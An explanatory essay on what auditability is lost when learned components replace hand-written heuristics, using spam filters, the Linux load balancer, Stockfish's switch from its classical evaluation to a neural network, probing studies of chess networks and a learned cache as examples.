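# What auditability is lost when learned components replace hand-written heuristics

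## What a hand-written rule lets people check

A heuristic is a hand-written rule or formula that makes a good enough choice when finding the best one would take too much computation. Chess engines, compilers, databases, network routers and spam filters have long relied on heuristics, and a programmer could find out why such a system had made a choice by reading its source code. In many of these systems, a learned component now makes the choice. Its behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training program fits to data. For example, the chess engine Stockfish used to score positions with formulas its developers wrote, and now scores them with a neural network.

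Engineers replace hand-written rules with learned components because the learned components often perform better. The change may reduce auditability, which is how far people can verify, debug and answer for what a system does. Judging the loss requires knowing how auditable the old rules were, and they were less auditable than people tend to remember.

### A spam rule and a spam model

A hypothetical spam filter moves a message to the spam folder if the sender is not in the user's address book, the message contains a link, and the subject line contains the word "prize". The filter will miss most spam, but anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do with a message that nobody has sent yet.

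A small model can replace the hand-written rule. The programmer lists a thousand words and gives each a starting weight of zero. To score a message, the program adds the weights of the listed words that occur in it, plus a constant, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A message with p above 0.5 goes to the spam folder. To train the model, the program takes a message that a person has labelled 1 for spam or 0 for legitimate and computes p. The error is the label minus p, and the program adds the error times a small step size to the weight of every listed word in the message. For the first message, z is 0, so p is 0.5. If that message is spam, the error is 0.5, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight of each listed word in it rises by 0.05, whether the word is "prize" or "Tuesday". After several hundred thousand messages, the weight of "Tuesday"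 might be −0.137, and no programmer will have chosen that number or documented a reason for it.

People still choose the data, the labels, the form of the model and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the usual sequence, in which engineers collect data, train a model, test it on separate data, and go back to the data or the training when the test fails. No one in that sequence writes a rule that leads from a message to a verdict. In a neural network, layers of intermediate sums separate the input from the output, and a single weight no longer corresponds to a single word.

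Suppose both filters mark a school's notice about its prize-giving evening as spam. The programmer who maintains the rule sees that three conditions were true and adds an exception for "prize-giving". The exception can move only messages with that phrase in the subject line. The programmer who maintains the model can list what each word added to the score, but may find forty small contributions, none of them decisive. Lowering the weight of "prize" by hand would change the score of every message that contains the word. Programmers usually add school notices to the training data and retrain the model instead. Retraining may change all thousand weights and cause a regression, a case that the new version handles worse than the old one, such as a previously delivered message that now goes to spam.

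### What auditability consists of

Verification means showing, by proof or test, that a system has a stated property. Debugging means finding the cause of a bad result and fixing it without breaking something else. Accountability means being able to identify who or what caused a decision, explain the decision to the people it affects, and correct it.

Writers on AI governance usually define auditability by what an assessor can establish about a system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a system's capacity for independent assessment against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and did. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), a defensible audit verdict must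 also identify the responsible component or chain of responsibility.

Good records can satisfy much of this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. But a company could log exactly which model version caught the school's notice, on what input and with whose approval, and its engineers might still not know why the notice got its score or how to change that score safely. Engineers need more specific abilities, and the two spam filters differ on each of them.

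| Ability | Three-condition rule | Thousand-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | One sentence | A thousand numbers, legible only one at a time |
| Trace one decision | Check three conditions | Add up the weights of the words present |
| Prove a property | "Mail from a known sender always gets through" follows from the text | Arithmetic can settle simple claims, but training gives no reason for them to hold |
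| Predict a new case | Read the rule | Run the model |
| Repair one fault | Add an exception | Add examples, retrain, test everything again |
| See what an update changed | Compare two versions of the text | Compare outputs on many test messages |
| Name who is responsible | The author of the line | Whoever chose the data and approved the release; nobody for a single weight |

Learned models also allow some checks. A linear model only adds up weighted inputs, so people can trace its output exactly, and a thousand weights are few enough to inspect. Experiments are needed to show how much of this checking is still possible in networks with millions of weights.

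How much a loss of auditability matters depends on the component's place in the system. An advisory component only chooses among options that other code has already found to be valid. In the compiler toolkit LLVM, for example, the inlining rules decide whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's body. The program computes the same result either way, so a poor choice only makes it slower or larger. A deciding component's output takes effect directly. If the spam model deletes mail outright, the user can lose a legitimate message when a score is wrong.

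When a learned component is only advisory, people can check that results will be correct by verifying the surrounding code, without examining the model. But a proof that the program still computes the right answer doesn't rule out very slow output or runaway compile times. Shyamsunder (2026) points out in *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* that users treat these as bugs too.

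### Hand-written code can be opaque too

The comparison so far favors the hand-written rule because that rule has only three conditions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. He distinguishes three properties that people conflate. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole computation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

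A long enough list of rules fails the first test, and Lipton thought an unwieldy one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The spam model's weights may not pass the second. A weight seems to measure how strongly a word points to spam, but its value depends on which other words are on the list. In Lipton's example, vaccination may have a positive or negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three properties.

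Even a short rule can be hard to check. Microsoft routes traffic on its wide-area network with a simple heuristic called demand pinning, which sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path and then optimises the rest. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives a five-node example in which this works badly. Node 1 has 100 units to send to node 2, node 2 has 100 to send to node 3, and node 1 has 50 to send to node 3. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units, and a detour from 1 to 3 can carry 50. With the threshold at 50, the heuristic sends the 50-unit demand through node 2, where it takes up half of both links, and the network delivers 150 units in total. Sending that demand along the detour would have delivered all 250.

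Namyar and colleagues then built MetaOpt, a tool that searches for the inputs on which a heuristic falls furthest behind the optimum. On one large network, it found traffic patterns for which demand pinning fell short by 33.9% of total capacity. Restricting the search to realistic traffic reduced the gap by less than 1%. Operators could read the whole rule but had not known this about it. The patterns also showed that the heuristic did badly when small demands travelled long paths, so pinning only those demands whose shortest path has few hops cut the gap by a factor of 12.5. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) aims to automate that diagnosis by describing the regions of input where a heuristic underperforms and the choices that cause it.

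Hand-written rules can also become hard to check as they accumulate, as they did in the Linux scheduler. The scheduler assigns threads, or units of running work, to processor cores, and its load balancer moves threads from busy cores to idle ones. In 2001 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, doubted that people could "screw up the few hundred lines too badly". *The Linux Scheduler* (Lozi, Lepers and colleagues, 2016) reported four bugs that left cores idle while threads waited. Typical workloads lost 13–24% of their performance, and one scientific program ran 138 times faster after the fixes. The bugs caused no crashes, and in a database test each idle spell lasted only a few hundred milliseconds, too short for the standard monitoring tools to register. Lozi and colleagues could still write a checker to detect the problem on a running system, because the scheduler's intended behaviour can be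 stated in one sentence, that no core may stay idle while work is waiting.

The load balancer has since grown to about 10,000 lines. *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (Goel, Mikek and colleagues, 2023) describes its maintenance as trial and error, in which an expert notices that some workload has slowed down, maintainers discuss it, and someone writes a patch. A release note for the 2019 rewrite warned that some workload would perform worse, but nobody could tell which one, even though anyone could read every changed line.

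The heuristic's constants also caused problems. In version 5.7, the balancer ignored any imbalance below a fixed minimum, so one group of cores could stay at three tasks while the group beside it had two, and some tasks got less than their share of processor time. In version 5.10, developers added a counter that lowers the minimum after each failed attempt to move a task. Goel and colleagues then modelled version 6.8 and found a sequence in which the balancer moved a task only back and forth between two cores, and that task got less than 60% of the running time of others.

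They found it with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The user describes the heuristic and the system around it, states a property, and asks for any workload that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for every workload the description allows. An undergraduate who knew the load balancer found bugs this way in three weeks. The method is limited because it checks a separate description of the heuristic rather than the code, handles only small instances, and cannot treat several interacting heuristics separately.

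Proofs that a heuristic comes close to the optimum are rarer, and production compilers run their heuristics without them. Shyamsunder proves such a bound for a simplified inlining procedure. Each choice at a call site occupies certain lines of the instruction cache, a small fast memory for code, and a line that x call sites share delays each of them by ax + b. The procedure flips a choice whenever the flip lowers that site's own delay. Every flip also lowers a global quantity by at least one. With N call sites, E cache lines, and no a above A or b above B, that quantity starts at no more than E(AN² + BN), so the procedure must stop within that many flips. By a theorem from game theory, the total delay where it stops is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. Shyamsunder checked the argument by machine in the proof assistant Rocq. The bound is loose, and it covers only cache delays and functions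 that contain no further calls to consider.

Hand-written heuristics therefore set a modest baseline for auditability. People often did not understand how their heuristics behaved, and some serious faults went unnoticed for years. But the rules were written out, so once someone suspected a fault, they could trace it to particular conditions, by patient reading or with a tool, and change those conditions, sometimes by editing one line.

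### What early practitioners expected

Engineers described this trade-off before most of the replacements happened. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summarised it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input shifts, or someone adds or removes an input, training may change the weights of all the others, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. If a team trains a second model to correct the first, improving the first can make the whole system less accurate. The paper also cites a failure of ordinary code at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because nobody had removed obsolete experimental code.

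Two years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presented the same change as progress. In *Software 2.0* (2017) he treated the training data as the real source code and the weights as the compiled program. Programmers would fix a failure by adding labelled examples of it. He conceded that many fields would face a choice between a "90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't", and that networks can fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases from their data. But he also noted that a typical network performs the same number of operations on every input and uses a fixed amount of memory, which all but rules out infinite loops and memory leaks. Some properties are therefore easier to establish for a network than for a large hand-written program. Karpathy expected networks to take over from written code, but the blog Bytepawn objects in *Karpathy* (2025) that this has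 not happened, and most working systems contain both.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about how these replacements affected auditability varies widely in quality. Development records, such as the change histories of open-source projects, show what changed, when, and often with what measured effect. They seldom give full reasons, and outsiders can't read the records of closed products. Experiments and benchmark tests can isolate a single cause, but each benchmark covers only a particular mix of work, and the Linux load balancer shows how much a benchmark can miss. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, but the running system may differ from the one the proof describes.

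Company reports describe systems at full scale, which almost nobody else can observe, but the company chooses what to publish. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because firms rarely share the results. Recall and investigation files have legal force and deal with real harm, but they begin after something has gone wrong and cover defects and duties more than mechanisms. Disclosure records, such as a platform's published counts of the posts it removed, cover a huge number of decisions, but the platform defines the categories.

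Engineers' accounts are often the only source for why a team kept or dropped an old rule, and they come from small groups with a stake in the answer. The most direct evidence on whether people can keep oversight comes from trials of hybrid designs, in which fixed rules limit, check or can replace a learned component's output. The inventors of a design usually run these trials themselves, in simulation, and test it against the failures they thought of.

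## Development records of game engines

Volunteers develop the chess engine Stockfish in public, so anyone can read each code change, the results of the games that tested it and, usually, the developers' reasons for making it. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network for scoring positions, and in July 2023 they deleted the hand-written formula it replaced. The record covers the whole replacement, including the three years in which the engine contained both.

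### Search and evaluation

A chess engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search plays through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and the evaluation scores the position. The search then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. Stockfish uses a variant of alpha-beta search, which saves time by skipping lines that cannot affect the result. For instance, once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it does not examine the other replies.

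The evaluation is advisory because the search considers only legal moves. A wrong score can make Stockfish play badly but can't make it play an illegal move, and searching a few moves further ahead often corrects the error.

### The hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's old scoring formula, which its developers call the classical evaluation, added up named terms. Material counted the pieces, mobility counted the squares they could move to, and king safety measured how exposed each king was. Another term rewarded passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on their way to promotion. The Stockfish 12 source code, distributed by Debian, lists the numbers behind these terms, with comments explaining them. The formula deducted 55 of the engine's internal units for a trapped rook in the middlegame and 13 in the endgame, and doubled the penalty if the king could no longer castle. The program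 calculated a middlegame score and an endgame score, then blended them according to how many pieces were left.

The same file contains a function called trace, which prints every term for a position. Its comment reads "Useful for debugging". Suppose Stockfish keeps choosing moves that lead to positions where White has a passed pawn close to promotion but a Black knight stands directly in front of it. The engine scores these positions as good for White, and White fails to win. A developer prints the terms for one such position (the numbers are invented, in units of one pawn).

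| Term | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| Mobility | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| King safety | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Passed pawns | 1.45 | 0.00 | +1.45 |
| Total | | | +1.10 |

The passed pawn's bonus is larger than the whole advantage. In the function for passed pawns, the developer finds that any passed pawn that far advanced gets 1.45, whether or not it can move. The developer adds a condition that cuts the bonus to 0.50 when a piece blocks the pawn, which lowers the total to +0.15. Positions without a blocked passed pawn keep their old scores. The developer then has the new version play thousands of games against the old one, because an edit that looks sensible can still weaken the engine. The real code had a similar condition, which gave an extra bonus only when the square in front of the pawn was empty.

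Some of the terms were much harder to follow. The king-safety function added up about a dozen weighted quantities, subtracted 873 if the attacker had no queen, then squared the result and divided it by 4,096. No chess principle favors 873 over 850, and the developers tuned such values by playing test games. One of the quantities was the difference in mobility, so editing the mobility table also changed king safety. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for engine authors, warns that such hidden dependencies make an evaluation hard to maintain. But a developer who suspected a dependency could find it by reading the function.

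### How the network works

The replacement came from shogi, or Japanese chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 as NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Volunteers ported it to Stockfish.

In the version that Stockfish first adopted, each input stands for one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. The input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 if it isn't. Each king has about 41,000 possible combinations, of which at most 30 are present at once. For each king, the first layer computes 256 sums, each over the weights of the inputs that are 1. When a knight moves, one input changes to 0 and another to 1, so the program subtracts the first input's 256 weights and adds the second's, instead of adding up every set again. A capture changes one more input, and after a king move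 the program must recompute that king's sums.

The network is fast enough to use inside a search because almost all its weights are in the layer that needs the least recomputing. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the first layer has 10.5 million parameters, while the three layers after it, which turn the sums into a score, have only 17,500 in total. With the network, Stockfish still examined about 50 million positions per second.

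The chess site Lichess found that its servers took about as long to search 2.25 million positions with the network as 4 million with the old formula. The engine still played better with the network because the scores were more accurate.

A developer can print the network's 10.5 million first-layer weights, but none of them has a label like "trapped rook". In June 2021 Tomasz Sobczyk extended Stockfish's printout to cover the network as far as he could. *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), from Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reproduces his example, a position in which White is a pawn down. The classical evaluation was −1.00, a clear advantage for Black, and the printout broke it into thirteen terms, including a credit to White for mobility and a debit for Black's passed pawns. The network's score was +1.54, a clear advantage for White, and the printout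 split it into two parts, labelled material and positional. The material part favoured Black by 0.57, so White's advantage came entirely from the positional part, which the printout did not break down further.

Sobczyk also printed a value for each piece, which the program calculated by removing that piece alone and scoring the position again. One of Black's central pawns had a value of +0.12 for White, so removing it would have lowered White's score slightly. A strong player might guess that the pawn was in the way of Black's own pieces. A developer could have checked such a guess against the classical terms, at least for the old formula. Researchers have since looked for human concepts inside the network with probes, small models trained to predict a concept from the network's internal values.

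### Two evaluations in one engine, 2020 to 2023

The network entered the official code on 6 August 2020, at first as an option that was off by default. The Stockfish project announced that in a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network had won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drawn the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 63% of the available points. On the Elo rating scale used in chess, a player rated d Elo above an opponent is expected to score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. A 63% score therefore corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo, a very large gain for a single change to a top engine.

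Later that month the developers combined the two evaluations. According to an archived wiki page, *Stockfish NNUE*, the patch used the network when material was fairly even and the faster classical formula when one side was far ahead, and it made the engine up to 10% faster. In the code of Stockfish 12, the program also checked the classical formula's result. If the score was close to even despite lopsided material, the program discarded that score and ran the network.

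The developers combined the old formula and the network for speed and strength, in what resembles a hybrid design, and they stopped improving the formula. The formula was never used to check the network, and no code compared their scores to flag disagreements. When one score did override the other, the network's score overrode the formula's.

### The removal

Sources disagree on when the chess engine Stockfish removed its classical evaluation. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a post on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Soszynski (2023) dated the removal to 11 July and asked what the "Use NNUE" setting now did. The project's wiki, as quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, gave the date as August. The code history shows that July is correct, because *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (Next Chess Move, 2023) lists a commit, or recorded code change, from 13 July that tidies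 up after the deletion.

The maintainers explained the removal in the commit message, which Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces. They had kept the old evaluation "in frozen form" for five releases, but it had not led to the new network inputs or search improvements they hoped for. It made up roughly 25% of the code. The engine still used it only where a difference in material had nearly decided the game, because speed mattered more than accuracy there. The maintainers called it "probably the best of its class" but saw little reason to keep maintaining it. They did not discuss its use for debugging or for explaining a score.

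Three tests of 100,000 games each measured how much removing the old evaluation weakened the engine. In the first, the version without it won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew 49,492, scoring 49.66% of the points, a loss of 2.35 Elo. The other two tests showed losses of 1.74 and 1.70 Elo. The margin of error was about one Elo each time, so the loss was real but tiny. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that a program loses about as much in fast games when it runs 1% slower.

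Stockfish's developers adopted the network because it made the engine stronger, but they deleted the readable formula even though this made the engine slightly weaker. By then the old code added little playing strength and had no other official purpose, so the work of maintaining it was reason enough to remove it.

Some users objected to the procedure. In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a GitHub discussion, one of them argued that the change had gone through by "The Director's will" and would have failed Stockfish's usual test for simplifications, which are changes that delete code without weakening the engine. Earlier in the discussion, another participant had pointed out that a second, smaller network now served the same purpose as the old formula and added more Elo.

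### What the objectors said was lost

The most persistent critic on TalkChess was amchess, who develops ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish. He accepted that the network was stronger, but argued that the classical evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched ideas in strategy books, so a programmer could turn them on or off to imitate a player of a given level. A player could also compare the two evaluations to see where the network departed from familiar principles. He called the network a black box with thousands of factors whose weights were unknown. The weights are public, but nobody can look up what they mean. Another member, carldaman, wrote that the network gave pure strength but took away style.

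A member called syzygy defended the decision. The official program had never let users adjust the classical terms through its settings, so changing them already meant modifying the source code. The old versions were still available, and anyone could maintain a copy that kept the formula. He also doubted that the formula had ever made Stockfish play like a human. Later in the thread, he said that the removal was a judgement call by the maintainers and that it was hard to justify using the project's testing capacity on code that did not make the engine stronger.

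Syzygy was right that the old evaluation is still accessible. A player can install Stockfish 16, the last release that includes it, and print its terms for any position, and ShashChess kept the formula for its handicap mode. But those terms add up to the old formula's score, not the network's. If a newer version makes a strange move, the printout may describe the position as a human would, but it can't show which part of the network's calculation produced the move.

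It is harder to find out how many people used the readable terms. The code history doesn't record who ran the trace function or whether its printout ever helped anyone find a fault, but other sources give a few examples. In a Lichess thread titled *how can stockfish rate a position to be 50 or greater*, someone used a public web page that recalculated the evaluation term by term to trace an implausibly high score to a function called "winnable". The poster linked to its line in the code and estimated that the score would have been about +6.62 without it. A course page at the University of Vermont used part of the formula to show students how an engine scores a position. In the TalkChess thread *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?* (2024), a member asked which engines still let a person change the value of a piece by hand, as an easy way to experiment.

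These people were users, a teacher and the developer of another engine, and none of them described a Stockfish developer using the printout to fix a fault. Sobczyk's patch suggests that at least one developer still cared about the feature in 2021. On this evidence, people could read the terms and outsiders valued being able to, but how much the project itself depended on this is unknown.

### What people can still check

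The search is still ordinary code. Michael Chaly pointed out in the 2024 thread that it contains hand-written piece values, because some of the rules for skipping moves need a quick estimate of what a capture gains. Some hand-written rules also remain around the network. In a copy of the 2025 source, they adjust the network's score for the amount of material on the board, move it toward zero as the game approaches a draw under the fifty-move rule, and keep it out of the range reserved for positions whose result is known. The evaluation file had shrunk from nearly 1,100 lines in Stockfish 12 to little more than a hundred. The trace function is still described in a comment as giving the values of "each evaluation term", though it now prints only figures from the network.

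The network is public. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, anyone who submits a network must release it under a licence that lets others use it freely. The network's file name contains the first twelve digits of its SHA-256 hash, which is computed from the file's contents, so users can check which network a copy of the engine contains.

New networks must also pass the same tests as changes to the code, first in fast games and then in slower ones. The project's testing system, Fishtest, runs these games on volunteers' computers, and by 2023 it could use tens of thousands of processor cores. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes its sequential test, in which the tester sets two hypotheses, for example that the change loses 0.5 Elo and that it gains 1.5. As results come in, the program computes how likely they are under the second hypothesis relative to the first, and it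 stops when this ratio is high enough to accept the change or low enough to reject it. The test works equally well for a readable rule and an unreadable network because it uses only game results.

A pass means that the new version scores more points on average, but it doesn't show which positions that version handles worse. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without the classical evaluation. It included a second, smaller network that Stockfish had added for easily decided positions. In September 2026, Stockfish removed that network in version 19 and reported that the engine now played better in positions where the small network had underperformed. This fix required removing a whole network, while the blocked pawn in the worked example needed one new condition.

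The score's meaning also changed. A score of +1.0 used to mean an advantage worth about one pawn. The network's output was much less closely related to material, so the developers rescaled it, and Stockfish now defines +1.0 as a 50% chance of winning. Players can no longer relate the number to anything on the board, but the new definition is easier to test because anyone with enough games can count how often positions scored +1.0 end in a win.

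### The engine in 2026

Human chess concepts have partly returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates to 31 January, gave the network information about which pieces threaten which. The commit text in *Stockfish TI is coming* describes the new inputs as pairs of pieces on particular squares. Version 19, released on 5 September according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), dropped the redundant inputs and added ones for pairs of pawns. In the classical evaluation, developers decided what counted as a threat and set the bonus for it. They still decide what counts as a threat, but training now sets the weights.

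Stockfish's training procedure has become easier to repeat. In the 2023 GitHub discussion, one user asked several times for a description of the training that didn't require reading source code, and complained that they couldn't find one. With version 18, Stockfish moved to automated training with standardised recipes, so others can reproduce a network from the same data and steps.

Stockfish's first networks learned from the scores of moderate-depth searches on millions of positions. Later ones relied on data from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine built around a much larger neural network, and by version 17 Stockfish's developers called that data essential. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network. A developer who traces a strange evaluation back to its training examples will now find scores from another neural network, which aren't broken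 down into named terms either.

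## Experiments on what can be read out of a trained network

Researchers have tried to recover from trained networks the kind of explanation that Stockfish's named terms used to provide, both in chess and in caches, job schedulers and network controllers. They have often found human concepts inside a network, but have found it much harder to show that the network's decisions depend on those concepts.

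### Fitting the old terms to the new scores

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that imitates a complex one. To build one for a chess network, a researcher takes many positions, records the network's score for each, and calculates the old formula's terms for the same positions. A program then looks for the weights that bring the weighted sum of the terms closest to the network's scores. Researchers measure the fit with r². They divide the surrogate's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average score, then subtract the result from 1. An r² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's scores exactly, and an r² of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average.

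The fit doesn't show how much each term matters, because terms overlap. A side with extra pieces usually has more mobility too. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the r² among the terms by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they can be added. Suppose that material alone gives an r² of 0.40, mobility alone gives 0.10, and the two together give 0.45. Material adds 0.40 if it goes in first and 0.35 if it goes in second, so it gets 0.375. Mobility adds 0.10 or 0.05, so it gets 0.075, and the two shares add up to 0.45. Thirteen terms have more than six billion possible orders, so programs average over a random sample of them.

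In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) applied both methods to Stockfish 14.1, which still contained the old formula alongside the network. They sampled 100,000 positions from a set that Leela Chess Zero had generated and fitted the thirteen classical terms to the network's scores. The terms explained less than half of the variance. The Shapley values show where the two evaluations differ.

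| Term | Contribution to the network's score | Contribution to the classical score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (bonuses for certain sets of pieces) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Six other terms together | 0.009 | 0.026 |

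The classical column adds up to 1 because the formula is the sum of its terms. The network's column should add up to the surrogate's r², but it comes to about 0.75, which doesn't fit with "less than half". The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the comparisons between terms are safer to use than the totals. A linear surrogate also can't distinguish a network that ignores the old terms from one that combines them in a more complicated way, for example by giving king safety more weight while the queens are on the board.

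Among the important terms, king safety changed the most, with its contribution falling from 0.086 to 0.019. Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network has its own, better way of evaluating king safety, not that it neglects the king. They examined by hand positions in which the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The old formula often overrated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network's scores were more realistic. The network's scores also reflected forks, mating attacks and pawn promotions that were still several moves away, which the old engine could find only by searching.

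They could not say what that way is. A developer learns from the experiment that the old king-safety term describes the network poorly, but gets no new term to read or edit. The experiment also took its terms from the hand-written formula, so anyone repeating it on a current version of Stockfish has to get them from an old version.

### Looking inside with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept, such as whether White has two bishops, from a network's internal values. To train one, a researcher runs the network on many positions, records the values that one layer computes, and labels each position for the concept. If the probe does well on positions it has not seen, the layer carries information about the concept.

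The best-known use of probes in chess is on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network could not have come from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes on all 20 layers at many stages of training. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 concepts of their own. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board, to see what the network's computation had added, and on random numbers, to check that a probe could not learn just any labels it was given.

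Many concepts could be read out of the network. By 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. In all twelve of the extreme cases where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula did not need to account for such half-finished exchanges because its search would play them out.

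For threats and material imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggested that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. They also stated that a probe measures correlation, so it may detect something that only tends to accompany the concept, and it can't show that the network uses the information detected.

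### Hiding a concept from the network

In chess, researchers can directly test whether a concept matters by training a network without it and counting the games the network loses. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), did this with the training script of Stockfish 15.1. They trained one regular network and six restricted ones, removing every position with a particular concept from each restricted network's training data. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one.

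| Concept hidden in training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was a control that they invented and expected to be useless, and its loss was within the margin of error.

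Probes on the regular network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, although hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much. Across the six concepts, linear probe accuracy and Elo loss had a correlation of 0.69. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the restricted networks, which were trained without the concept, as on the regular one. Because a probe can detect a concept that was absent from training, a successful probe is weak evidence that the network relies on the concept.

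The drop in probe accuracy when a concept was missing from training was a better sign of the concept's importance. With a small neural network as the probe, this drop correlated at 0.92 with the Elo loss. But the experiment covered only six concepts, and removing positions may also remove other knowledge. The method also requires training a new network for each concept, which outsiders can do with Stockfish but not with a closed product.

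Pálsson and Björnsson also found that linear probes can miss information that a network contains. They trained a network to compress a chess position into a few dozen numbers and then reconstruct it. As training continued, the reconstruction held at least as much information about White's queen as before, but a linear probe on the compressed numbers recovered less of it.

That result matters for *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), which examined a different kind of chess network. The network is a transformer, the type behind language models, with 270 million parameters, and it plays at grandmaster level without search. In its early layers, the best probes recognised concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre with roughly 80–85% accuracy, but by layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%. Lomasov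 and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers closest to the chosen move use representations alien to people.

The concepts may instead still be present in a more complicated form, a possibility McGrath and colleagues acknowledged for AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues tried a neural probe, and its accuracy also declined with depth. But it did worse than the simpler probes throughout, perhaps because their main dataset had only 1,500 positions, while Pálsson and Björnsson gave their probes a million.

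Lomasov and colleagues also tested probes on Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in random order. Accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% when a probe trained on standard chess was applied to Chess960 positions. This drop is a problem for auditors because unusual cases are often the ones that need explaining.

### A learned cache

Chess players had named their concepts long before anyone built a network, but engineers who replace a caching rule have far fewer named concepts to start from. A cache has little room, so its policy decides which item to remove when a new one arrives. A common heuristic removes the item that has gone unused for longest. The best possible policy removes the item whose next use is furthest away. No running system can know which item that is, but a network can learn to imitate the policy from recordings of past programs.

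Sixt, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing a Caching Model*, studied such a network at Google. They explained that engineers wanted more than good performance because, when a service fails, the people running it need to find the conditions that led to a decision and then correct either the policy or the conditions.

The researchers first tested the simplest explanation, that the network had memorised which addresses were popular in each phase of a program, by building a lookup table that did exactly this. On a recording of the compression program bzip, 62.1% of requested items were in the cache with the table and 64.5% with the network. On a fluid simulation, the figures were 0.1% with the table, 30.8% with the network and 31.3% with the ideal policy. Popularity alone could not explain the network's decisions on most programs.

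Next, the researchers looked at how the network's internal values changed over time, and edited the recordings to find out why. In bzip, several values jumped shortly before the end of a phase. The jumps disappeared when the researchers removed the streams, which are runs of consecutive memory addresses like those a loop over an array produces. In another program, one value changed sign exactly when two streams switched. Removing those two streams made almost no difference, but removing a third, longer stream did, so an engineer who relied on the timing would have blamed the wrong part of the input.

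In these experiments, Sixt and colleagues found that streams and phases affected the network, but they did not find a rule that an engineer could use to predict what it would evict. They also found that the network stored separate learned values for each memory address, so it could not apply what it had learned when the same program ran with its memory at different addresses.

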